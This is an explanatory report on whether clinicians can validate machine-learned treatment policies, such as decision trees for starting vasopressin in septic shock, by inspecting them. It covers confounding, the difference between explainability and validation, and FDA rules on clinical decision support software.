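# Explainability of machine-learned treatment recommendations, and whether clinicians can validate them by inspecting a model's splits

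## Learned treatment recommendations and how they are made

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. In many systems, the recommendations come from rules that experts wrote. Other systems learn a treatment policy from the records of thousands of past patients. A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to every patient based on recorded characteristics such as age and blood pressure. Developers often let clinicians look at the learned rule so they can judge it against their own practice.

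In an invented example, a 64-year-old woman is in intensive care with septic shock. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. In septic shock, intravenous fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure, so the patient needs a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. More than 40% of such patients die in hospital, according to Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The woman is receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, at 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Her blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen, is 3.1 millimoles per litre. A recommendation appears on the screen to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, now. Her doctor had planned to wait, and needs a way to judge whether to follow the recommendation.

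According to *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (2026), the 2021 international sepsis guideline only weakly suggests adding vasopressin once norepinephrine reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms, a range based on expert practice rather than randomised trials. The guideline therefore does not settle when to add the drug. Calling the software advisory and leaving the decision to the doctor is not enough either. Habli and colleagues point out that a doctor who works out an independent answer gains little from the software, while one who accepts its advice blindly gives up both control and understanding of the decision.

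### Prediction and prescription

Predicting how likely a patient is to die is a different task from prescribing the treatment that would make death less likely, and software that does one well may do the other badly. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with diabetes. A risk score identifies people who are likely to develop the disease but doesn't indicate what to do for them. To choose a drug, a doctor needs to know how much it would change a person's risk.

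A simple rule for turning predictions into treatment recommendations, such as "treat the patients with the best outlook", can lead to bad decisions even when the predictions are accurate. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from advanced lung cancer. A model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients whose tumours grew faster before treatment. A doctor who reads the prediction may then withhold palliative radiotherapy from these patients because they seem unlikely to live long enough to benefit, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

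Suppose that when every patient received radiotherapy, 30% of those with fast-growing tumours and 60% of those with slow-growing tumours lived for six months, and that without it the figures would be 15% and 58%. Under the new rule, six-month survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 30% to 15%, and nobody gains. Yet the model looks better than before, because the gap between the two groups has widened from 30 to 45 percentage points.

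Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this case is not isolated. They proved that, in a simple setting with one yes/no characteristic and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, a non-trivial set of models harm a group of patients while still distinguishing good from bad outcomes as well as before, or better. The conditions for harm do not depend on how well the model performed on past data. High accuracy on such data, even from outside hospitals, therefore does not guarantee that using the model to choose treatments is safe or beneficial. The confusion between accurate prediction and good treatment advice has persisted. A review from October 2026, *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, still cautions that most available models in its field estimate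 how patients fare under the care they already get, and should not be mistaken for validated tools for choosing a treatment.

### Why prescription is harder

Clinicians can check a model's predictions against what later happens to patients. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of death, about 40 of them will die. A treatment recommendation cannot be checked this way, because each patient's outcome is observed only under the treatment they received. If a patient receives vasopressin and survives, no one can know whether she would have survived without it.

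Statisticians write the two possibilities as potential outcomes: Y(1) is what happens to a patient with the treatment and Y(0) what happens without it. The quantity that a prescription needs is the average difference between them among patients with the same recorded characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

With death counted as 1 and survival as 0, a negative τ(x) means that the drug saves lives among patients of that kind. But every patient's record is missing either Y(1) or Y(0). *Making predictions under interventions* (2024), a study of heart-disease risk in New Zealand, explains that researchers can therefore compare factual predictions with observed data, but counterfactual predictions, about the treatment not taken, rest on assumptions that researchers cannot verify.

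A model has to fill the gap from other people. It estimates how the treated patient would have fared untreated by looking at similar patients who went without. That would work well if doctors chose treatments by tossing a coin, but they choose for reasons, and the reasons often bear on who survives. The distortion that results is confounding. Vasopressin is a good example. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reports that patients who received the drug when their norepinephrine dose or lactate was already higher died more often, and puts this down to how ill they were and not to the timing of the drug. Invented numbers for 200 patients make the mechanism plain:

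| | Received vasopressin | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Milder shock | 3 of 20 died (15%) | 16 of 80 died (20%) |
| Severe shock | 40 of 80 died (50%) | 12 of 20 died (60%) |
| All patients | 43 of 100 died (43%) | 28 of 100 died (28%) |

In this table, vasopressin lowers mortality in both milder and severe shock. A model trained only on the bottom row would estimate that the drug raises mortality, because doctors gave it mostly to patients who were already more likely to die. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that confounding can give an estimated effect the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

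The solution is to compare similar patients, here by reading the rows for milder and severe shock separately. For this to work, the records must contain every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, an assumption statisticians call unconfoundedness. Patients of each kind must also have had some chance of receiving either treatment. If doctors had given vasopressin to all hundred patients with severe shock, the records would contain no similar patients who went without it.

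A randomised controlled trial avoids confounding because it assigns treatment by chance. However, trials mostly estimate the effect on the average patient. Splitting a trial into subgroups to get more tailored estimates would take an infeasible number of participants, as van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues note. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) make much the same point in *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*. For vasopressin, even the average effect is in doubt, because neither of the major trials of adding it was conclusive. Developers therefore use hospital records, which are plentiful but confounded.

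### Trees, forests and repeated decisions

The learned rule can take several forms, and the easiest to read is a decision tree. A tree consists of splits, each a yes/no question about one recorded variable, and leaves, where the questions stop. All patients with the same answers reach the same leaf.

A decision tree for starting vasopressin might have three splits. The first separates patients by whether their norepinephrine dose is above 0.25 micrograms. Patients above that dose are then split by whether their mean arterial pressure is below 65, and the rest by whether their lactate is above 2. Of the four resulting leaves, those for low pressure and high lactate are marked "start vasopressin", and the other two are marked "wait". The woman's dose is 0.2 and her lactate is 3.1, so she reaches a leaf marked "start vasopressin". Her blood pressure doesn't affect the recommendation, because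 the tree uses it only for patients above the dose threshold. The tree doesn't use age at all, so a man of 30 with the same dose and a lactate of 2.1 would get the same recommendation.

The same tree structure can be used to predict, with each leaf holding the share of its past patients who died, or to prescribe, with each leaf holding a treatment. An algorithm trains a policy tree to recommend the treatment with the best estimated outcome in each leaf. *Policy Trees for Prediction* (Bertsimas and Peroni, 2024) describes the usual ways to keep the tree from fitting accidents in the data: limiting its depth, penalizing every additional split and requiring a minimum number of patients per leaf. It also notes that with medical records, developers often have to estimate first how patients would have fared under treatments they did not receive.

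A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, often several hundred. The algorithm grows each tree on a different random sample of patients, considers only a few randomly chosen variables at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. The average is usually steadier and more accurate than any single tree, but nobody can read hundreds of trees, so developers tend to summarise a forest by scoring how much its output depends on each variable. To recommend a treatment, they can use the forest to predict a patient's outcome with and without the drug, and take the difference. Here too, a model that predicts outcomes more accurately can give a worse estimate of the treatment's effect. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025), in *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, simulated a treatment that lowered mortality in patients in poor health and did little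 for the rest. A random forest predicted outcomes better than a linear model but estimated the treatment's effect less accurately, because it made errors on the sickest untreated patients, of whom there were few.

Trees and forests suit a decision that a doctor makes once. In septic shock the doctor can hold off now and reconsider in an hour, and reinforcement learning is a method for such repeated decisions. It uses a state (the patient's recorded condition at that moment), an action (the treatment) and a reward (a number that the developers attach to what follows). Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over the whole stay, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early system, the AI Clinician from Imperial College London, used 48 features of the patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors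 for every four-hour window. It was a proof of concept when Habli and colleagues described it in 2020. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the choice that the woman's doctor faces. Their action was to start vasopressin or not, hour by hour, and they derived the policy from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They set γ at 0.99, so a death 24 hours ahead counts for nearly four-fifths of its undiscounted weight.

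Someone has to choose the rewards. In OVISS, the penalty for a death was 20 points and the reward for reducing norepinephrine was 1. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, object that such small rewards can add up over many hours until they outweigh the penalty for death. A more basic difficulty is that reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error, which would be unethical on patients, as Wu and colleagues point out. The software instead learns from stored records of what doctors did, so the problems of the unseen outcome and confounding arise again.

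### What validation means

Validating a treatment policy means showing that following its recommendations gives patients outcomes at least as good as the alternative, usually the care they would otherwise get. Researchers also use the word more loosely. In prediction research, a "prospective validation" compares a model's forecasts with what happens to new patients. The lung-cancer model would pass such a test even while harming patients.

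Checking that software works as specified is a different and easier task. An engineer can run ten thousand patients through the three-split tree and confirm that each lands in the right leaf. But if training had used the bottom row of the table above, the tree would have recommended withholding vasopressin from everybody, and the software would still have passed every test. Habli and colleagues add that no specification can fully capture what clinicians want from such a system, because neither the clinicians nor the developers completely understand its intended function.

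A clinician may also look at a recommendation and find it reasonable. Murray and colleagues call this a "gut check" in their framework for reading AI studies, and distinguish it from studies of a tool in actual use, which they compare to phase 3 drug trials. OVISS shows why the distinction matters. In hospitals outside the original five, the learned policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors had started it in 31%. One intensivist may find that reckless, and another may find it overdue. Either reaction shows how well the policy fits the intensivist's existing beliefs but does not measure patient survival.

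The study found lower odds of death where care had matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81). This does not prove that following the policy reduced deaths, because, as Kalimouttou and colleagues caution, unrecorded differences between patients could have influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah also says, in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, that OVISS does not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

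The most direct way to find out is a cluster randomised trial, which van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues call the ultimate test. Researchers randomly assign groups of clinicians to have access to the model or not, then compare their patients' outcomes. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes a trial of similar design, known as VASSPR, that addresses a simpler version of the vasopressin question. Some hospitals aim to start the drug when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine, and others when they reach 0.4. The invented patient, at 0.2, would already be on vasopressin under the first strategy but not under the second. VASSPR compares fixed thresholds, so it does not test a learned policy. Trials that randomise access to a model are slow and expensive, and most AI tools in critical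 care, including OVISS, have yet to report any prospective use on patients.

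## What explainability means, and the argument that inspection validates

Because trials are rare, developers often show clinicians the decision tree itself, or a list of the variables that matter most to a model's output, which is quicker than running a trial. They usually call such a model explainable, but the word can refer to several different questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The doctor treating the invented 64-year-old with septic shock could ask how the software arrived at "start vasopressin", whether the drug helps patients like her, or whether patients fare better when doctors follow the software.

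### Transparency, explanation, justification and validation

A model is transparent if a person can follow it from input to output. The three-split vasopressin tree is transparent in this sense. The woman's doctor can trace her path to "start vasopressin" by hand and see that a lactate of 1.9 instead of 3.1 would have led to "wait". *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this property intrinsic interpretability and lists decision trees and linear models among its examples.

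A tree can still be too big to follow. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022) write a treatment policy as a short list of boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit for some of the patient's characteristics. They calculate that a tree equivalent to M boxes may need a depth of 2dM, because checking one box over d characteristics can take 2d yes/no questions. With 12 characteristics and five boxes, that is 120 questions in the worst case.

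A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a second method produces after training. Suppose the woman's recommendation came from a random forest of 500 trees. The developers might add a bar chart of variable importance, with lactate at the top and norepinephrine dose second. Or they might fit a surrogate tree, a small tree that imitates the forest's outputs. The surrogate could look identical to the transparent three-split tree, but it only approximates the forest, and its outputs will sometimes differ from the forest's. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

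A justification is evidence that the treatment works for the patients who will receive it. For this woman, it would be evidence that starting vasopressin at a dose of 0.2 and a lactate of 3.1 makes death less likely than waiting would. The tree diagram contains no such evidence. It does not show how many patients like her received the drug, how many of them died, or how similar they were to patients who did not receive it. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works rather than how the world works, and calls the terminology misleading.

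Validation concerns what happens to patients when doctors follow the whole policy. A policy can fail validation even if every recommendation has a good justification. For example, if the laboratory took three hours to return lactate results, doctors would get sound advice too late to use it.

Some published models are transparent but don't justify the treatments they predict. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) trained decision trees to reproduce physicians' decisions. In one dataset of 4,222 intensive care patients, the trees predicted whether the doctor would prescribe antibiotics from eight measurements, such as temperature and white blood cell count. The paper presents the trees as a way to understand and compare clinical practice, and they are useful for that. However, a doctor who checked such a tree against ordinary practice would find that the two agree, because the tree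 was trained to match that practice. If the doctors in the database prescribed too many antibiotics, the tree would reproduce that error.

The hyperbox policy of Tschernutter and colleagues is a harder case, because they trained it to improve outcomes. They used data on 1,056 patients from a 1990s HIV trial that randomly assigned people to zidovudine alone or zidovudine plus zalcitabine. The outcome was the rise in CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, after 20 weeks. The policy has five rules, and patients who fit any of them get both drugs. One possible patient is 35 years old and has 500 CD4 cells and 900 CD8 cells per cubic millimetre, no limits on daily activity and no history of drug use. The rules give this patient both drugs at a weight of 85 kilograms, zidovudine alone at 91, and both drugs again at 95.

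Anyone can verify that result from the printed rules, so the policy is transparent. But the rules don't show whether a 91-kilogram patient really does better on one drug, and Tschernutter and colleagues acknowledge that with real clinical data they could not know the policy's true value. They asked ten practitioners to rate how interpretable the policy was. All but one rated it above 5 out of 10, and nine said they would consider using its recommendations. The one who declined, a hospital doctor in Switzerland, had rated it 9. The researchers did not ask the practitioners whether the rules were medically right.

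A policy can also be validated without being explainable. If a cluster randomised trial found fewer deaths in hospitals that used the 500-tree forest, doctors would have a validated policy even though they couldn't trace how it reached any of its recommendations.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians who talk about explanations tend to mix these four things, and they don't always put transparency first. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care in 2024. The interviews covered their general views and then two scenarios with a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each patient, the screen showed the three factors that contributed most to the alert, according to each of two post hoc methods. In one scenario, the first method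 listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top, while the second left it out.

This disagreement did not trouble the participants much, provided the alert was correct. Six of the 14 said in some form that they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take any alert seriously and work out for herself what was wrong with the patient. Nine gave evidence and clinical usefulness as a reason for trust. One doctor said he would trust a system more quickly if it were shown always to do better than the clinicians in a hospital like his own, which would be validation as this report uses the term.

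Twelve participants also linked trust to how well the tool matched their own understanding of the patient, and seven wanted explanations to fit the way they already reason. Four said that a plausible explanation could either reinforce their view or make them reconsider it. Their practical requests included trends instead of single readings, the patient's history, an indication of how certain the system is, and explanations short enough to read on a busy ward. Some expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff.

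These findings apply only partly to treatment recommendations. The prototype predicted deterioration but did not recommend treatment. One senior doctor said he would trust it to tell him which patients to see first, but added, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use". Rahman and colleagues also chose only cases in which the alert was right, so the interviews show how clinicians react to a poor explanation of a correct output, but not how they would react to a convincing explanation of a wrong one.

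A year earlier, Gambetti and colleagues had reviewed 17 studies in which clinicians tried working decision support systems that gave explanations. They list mismatch with clinical reasoning among the persistent barriers to adoption, alongside mental workload and too little user involvement. Developers who want clinicians to use a system will see mismatch as a defect to remove, but a clinician who inspects a model to validate it relies on mismatch as a warning that something is wrong. If developers adjust the model or its explanations until clinicians find them familiar, agreement becomes weaker evidence that the model is right. Rudin mentions one such adjustment, in which the model, other things being equal, favours variables that experts have already named as important.

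Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

### Whether to replace opaque models, explain them or test them

A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Researchers disagree about what to do with black boxes, and Rudin would replace them with interpretable models. She proposes a rule, discussed in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody could use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Black boxes are expected to meet this standard rarely, if ever.

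Part of Rudin's case is that complex and simple models often differ negligibly in accuracy on structured data with meaningful variables, the kind found in a patient's chart, although many people assume that complex models predict better. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved performance more than switching algorithms did. The hyperbox study later found some support for her claim in treatment policies. On simulated patients, for whom the best treatment was known, policies with enough boxes did about as well as a deep neural network.

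She also argues that transparency helps users combine a model with what they know. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but some may not know the score omits it. The vasopressin tree also leaves out age, but the doctor can see this by reading the tree. A bar chart of the top three variables would not show it.

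Data-entry errors are also more likely with complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 items. If typists get 1% of items wrong, about 73% of forms will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The woman's path through the vasopressin tree uses two items, so the chance of an error is about 2%.

Rudin's sharpest criticism is that a second model, built to explain a black box, can reproduce its outputs while using different variables. In the American data she studied, age and criminal history both correlate with race, so an explanation model could use race to reproduce a risk score even if the score's formula never used it. She prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

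These are good reasons to prefer a readable model to an explained one, but they give less support for believing that the readable model is right about treatment. Her rule depends on comparing accuracy, and a treatment recommendation has no observed answer to compare with. Transparency does not correct confounding either. From the confounded totals in the invented table, an algorithm would learn to withhold vasopressin from everybody. That policy is a tree with no splits, which is as easy to read as a model can be but still reflects the confounding.

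Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share the distrust of post hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. They review ways explanation techniques fail when a clinician has to decide about an individual patient. Because suitable techniques are lacking, they recommend testing models rigorously, on the developers' own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to reach the goals associated with explainability. They caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

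In the same year, *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Babic and colleagues, made a related argument about regulation. A substantial proportion of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by then were black boxes, so requiring explanations for them would in practice mean requiring post hoc ones. Babic and colleagues argued that these would give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the black box better, as quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

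One reply is that a model affects patients only through the clinicians who use it, so a slightly less accurate tool that they understand and apply well could do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore or misuse. Testing treatment policies is also harder than the advice implies, because another hospital's records have the same missing outcomes and possibly the same confounding. The advice is still sound, but a convincing test of a treatment policy usually requires a trial.

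The philosopher Alex John London went further in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He pointed out that medicine has long relied on treatments whose mechanism nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it helps. Theories about mechanisms have also often been incomplete or wrong. London concluded that it is a mistake to sacrifice accuracy for explanations, and that evidence of a system's reliability should count for more.

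The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it supports only opaque models that have passed a comparable test. Doctors can accept lithium without knowing its mechanism because they have evidence of what it does to patients. A model without such evidence is more like an untried drug, whether it is a black box or a transparent tree. The tree's splits determine who gets vasopressin, but they don't show how the drug works or whether it saves anyone, so reading them can't replace the kind of evidence that made lithium acceptable.

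### What developers say inspection can do

Some researchers still argue that clinicians can check a treatment model by reading it. *Dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of cancer patients who benefit from a drug more than others do, and summarises each group with a decision tree. The paper states that "Assessing a tree's alignment with clinical reasoning is straightforward for clinicians", because they do not need to understand the modelling that produced the tree.

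The method first grows many forests, choosing splits that separate patients both by survival and by how much the treatment changes it. It then counts how often each pair of patients ends up in the same leaf, clusters the patients on that basis, and fits an ordinary decision tree to the cluster labels. The clinician sees only this final tree. Its thresholds were chosen because they reproduce the clusters well, so the reason for any one threshold lies partly in earlier steps that the tree doesn't show.

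In the same paper, Li and colleagues simulated randomised trials of 1,000 patients in which they knew who benefited (about a quarter), so the results show how often the readable rules picked out the right patients. In the simplest pattern, two yes/no characteristics determined who benefited. When the drug halved the hazard (the rate at which the disease progresses or patients die) for those patients, an average of 77% of the patients the method selected were ones who benefited. When the drug cut the hazard by 30%, the average was 47%. These averages include every simulated trial, even those in which the method's own check would have rejected the group it found, and they are better than the rival method's. With the weaker effect, more than half of the selected patients gained nothing from the drug, although the rules were just as easy to read. The simulated characteristics had no medical meaning.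 With real data, a clinician might catch some of these errors, but only by using knowledge from outside the tree.

Tschernutter and colleagues described the check more concretely in 2022. In their example, a rule restricts a drug to patients aged 60 or under, and a clinician may know that the drug does not work in older people or has severe side effects for them. In their questionnaire, they told the ten practitioners that with a black box it would not be possible "to compare the underlying decision logic with textbook knowledge". In an appendix, they add that transparent recommendations let practitioners decide when to trust the model and when it is suitable for deployment. This is a much stronger claim than that the rules are easy to read, because the purpose of validation is to decide whether a policy is fit for use on patients.

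### The argument in five premises

Neither paper spells out how one gets from reading a model to trusting it with patients. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs something like the following:

1. From the splits, a clinician can learn what the developers claim about the treatment, and on what grounds.
2. What the clinician sees is what the model computes.
3. Clinical knowledge separates right splits from wrong ones.
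4. The model lacks no fact that matters to the choice of treatment, or the clinician can supply it.
5. Clinicians who see the logic accept sound recommendations and reject unsound ones.

If all five hold, patients whose doctors follow the recommendations that pass inspection should do at least as well as they would otherwise. The argument needs every one of the five, as the vasopressin tree shows.

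In a policy tree, the split "lactate above 2" followed by "start vasopressin" means that patients in that leaf had better estimated outcomes with the drug. In a tree like those of Pace and colleagues, the same diagram would mean only that doctors tend to start the drug in such patients. A doctor who confuses the two meanings, or who doesn't know whether the estimate came from 30 patients or 3,000, is judging a different claim from the one the developers made. This is why the first premise includes grounds as well as claims.

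The second premise fails if the diagram is a surrogate for a forest and the two recommend different treatments for the woman. Her doctor would then be checking the reasons for a recommendation the forest did not make. A transparent tree avoids this problem, which is the main advantage Rudin claims for it.

Suppose that the display is faithful but that vasopressin helps only when lactate is above 4. The doctor knows that high lactate goes with severe shock, so a threshold of 2 looks reasonable, but so would a threshold of 4. The doctor's approval therefore can't be used to tell which is right. There is also little textbook knowledge against which to check the timing of vasopressin, and the guideline on it is tentative. A learned policy would be most valuable where its recommendations depart from existing practice, but this third premise is also least likely to hold there.

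The fourth premise has two sides. The woman's fingers may be turning dusky, a sign of poor circulation that vasopressin can worsen. If the tree has no variable for this, the doctor can notice it at the bedside and withhold the drug. A junior doctor in the interviews by Rahman and colleagues said more generally that many variables outside the routine observations go into a decision. But the same omission may also have distorted the tree's estimate of the drug's effect. If doctors in the past withheld vasopressin from patients with poor circulation, and those patients died more often because of their circulation, the records would make the drug look better than it is. The doctor can't correct that error by examining this woman, because the estimate was wrong for everyone in her leaf.

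A doctor with all the necessary knowledge might still fail to use it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, could lead a tired doctor to accept a neat set of splits without much thought. Another doctor might reject a sound recommendation because it differs from local habit. The junior doctor expected that data "in black and white" would always override someone's intuition when a clinical team disagreed. The fifth premise is a claim about behaviour, so testing it requires experiments with clinicians.

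All five premises also have to hold for the same recommendation. If each one held for 90% of recommendations, independently of the others, all five would hold for 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Inspection would not have shown the remaining recommendations to be right, though they could be.

Finding a fault in a model's rules requires much less than validating them. A doctor who notices that the HIV rules give one drug at 91 kilograms but two drugs at both 85 and 95 has good reason to question them. The doctor needs an accurate display of the rules and enough pharmacology to doubt that the benefit of a second drug would disappear and return within ten kilograms, but doesn't need to know which treatment is better at any of the three weights.

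## What regulators require clinicians to be able to review

In the United States, if doctors can review the basis of a software recommendation for themselves, and the software meets three other criteria, it is not legally a medical device and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. This gives developers a legal reason to show doctors that basis. European law has no such exemption and instead places duties on developers and hospitals, though most of these duties have yet to take effect.

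### The American exemption

Software that its makers intend for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device in American law, and many devices need FDA's clearance or approval before anyone can sell them. Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The relevant passage is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which now stands in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. It excludes CDS software that meets all four of these criteria:

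1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

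The law therefore requires independent review only as a condition for an exemption, and creates no general duty to explain a model. A developer who cannot explain a model may still sell it, but must treat it as a device.

Software that meets all four criteria can reach patients without the FDA examining whether it helps them, so the doctor's review partly replaces the agency's. Congress did allow the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring exempt software back under device regulation after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must first publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment, and must consider factors including whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation.

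The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to do, so a product could qualify even if some doctors never open its documentation.

### What FDA recommends showing the doctor

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the four criteria. FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance does not bind developers, who may use another approach that satisfies the statute.

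To let clinicians review recommendations independently, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, users and patients. It should also list the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and the data quality required. If a tree splits on kidney function, for instance, the software or labelling should specify which blood test it uses and how recent the result must be.

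The developer should then describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. FDA says this description should summarize the general approach, such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel or machine learning. It should also describe the data, so that doctors can judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. Finally, it should give the results of the developer's clinical validation studies and identify any groups of patients in whom the algorithm's performance is untested or varies widely.

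Finally, the output should show what information the software has and lacks about the patient. If a weight is missing from the record, or a potassium result looks like a typing error, the doctor should be able to see that before deciding.

The FDA adds that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", but it does not define "material". The phrase could cover a test result that the developer left out for convenience, or a fact that hospitals do not record and the developer therefore could not include, such as the dusky fingers of the hypothetical patient with septic shock.

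A tree diagram does not show most of these items. FDA mentions logic twice, saying that a summary of the approach "could include, for example, the logic or methods relied upon", and that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient will help a professional understand the recommendation. FDA does not ask for a printed tree, though one would be a good way to show both the logic and how it was applied.

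One of FDA's examples of inadequate disclosure is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling covers the software's purpose, users, patients and outputs. FDA would still regulate the software as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose which inputs the algorithm considers, gives no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, and does not describe "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

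The other example is software that ranks depression treatments based on outcomes in a database of clinical studies. Doctors know exactly which patient information the software uses. The product fails because the developer does not provide the full study reports, and because the software does not identify the studies that best match the patient or show considerations such as the drugs' warnings. No unreadable algorithm is involved, and a clearer diagram of how the software searches the database would not give doctors the missing evidence behind the ranking.

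### Decisions that leave no time for review

The FDA's position is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent-review criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA also cites automation bias, since people rely more on automated suggestions when they have to act urgently.

FDA's 2022 guidance counted time-critical use against software under the third criterion, which concerns recommendations. FDA has since dropped that test from the third criterion but still applies it under the fourth, as its officials Faruq and Deoras explained in a March 2026 webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The 6 January version kept the old wording in at least one place, possibly by oversight, according to the National Law Review, and the 29 January correction deleted it. The change makes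 little difference for most developers of urgent-care software. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington observed that FDA's overall approach to such software is the same and that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

FDA's examples give some idea of which software is exempt from oversight. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event can be exempt, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A tool that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to conservative care or a surgical referral can be exempt, but not one for acute back pain after trauma. Software can also be exempt if it estimates 90-day mortality after a lung transplant to help with planning, but not if it predicts death during the operation to guide immediate action. The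 examples give developers little guidance on predictions between one day and 90 days ahead. FDA also classes software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure as time-critical, without specifying how far ahead it predicts.

FDA would probably regulate the vasopressin tree as a device. Its examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's record to detect sepsis and raise an alarm, and a recommendation to start a drug in septic shock is at least as urgent. A policy like the one in OVISS, which reconsiders the decision every hour, might also fail the first criterion, because FDA considers software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to be analysing a pattern, even when the readings come from the patient's record.

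### Three invented products

Suppose a research group publishes a policy tree for adults with type 2 diabetes whose first drug no longer controls their blood sugar. The tree has four splits, on kidney function, weight, age and previous heart attack, and five leaves, each of which ranks the same three additional drugs by estimated outcomes. A company puts the tree into software for clinics.

This product could qualify for the exemption. It uses single measurements, which FDA treats as medical information, whereas readings from a continuous glucose monitor would count as a pattern. It gives a ranked list of options, which FDA accepts as supporting a decision. Choosing a diabetes drug is rarely an emergency, so doctors have time to read the basis for a recommendation. The company would still have to add information about data, validation and missing values, which the diagram lacks.

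If the software named only the top drug in each leaf, its regulatory status would be less certain. FDA regards software that outputs a specific treatment as failing the third criterion, but does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets everything else. With three plausible drugs, it looks hard to show that only one is appropriate. But one of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, and doctors making that decision often have more than one reasonable choice. The consultancy Hardian Health concludes in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that FDA now permits single recommendations more explicitly than it did in 2022.

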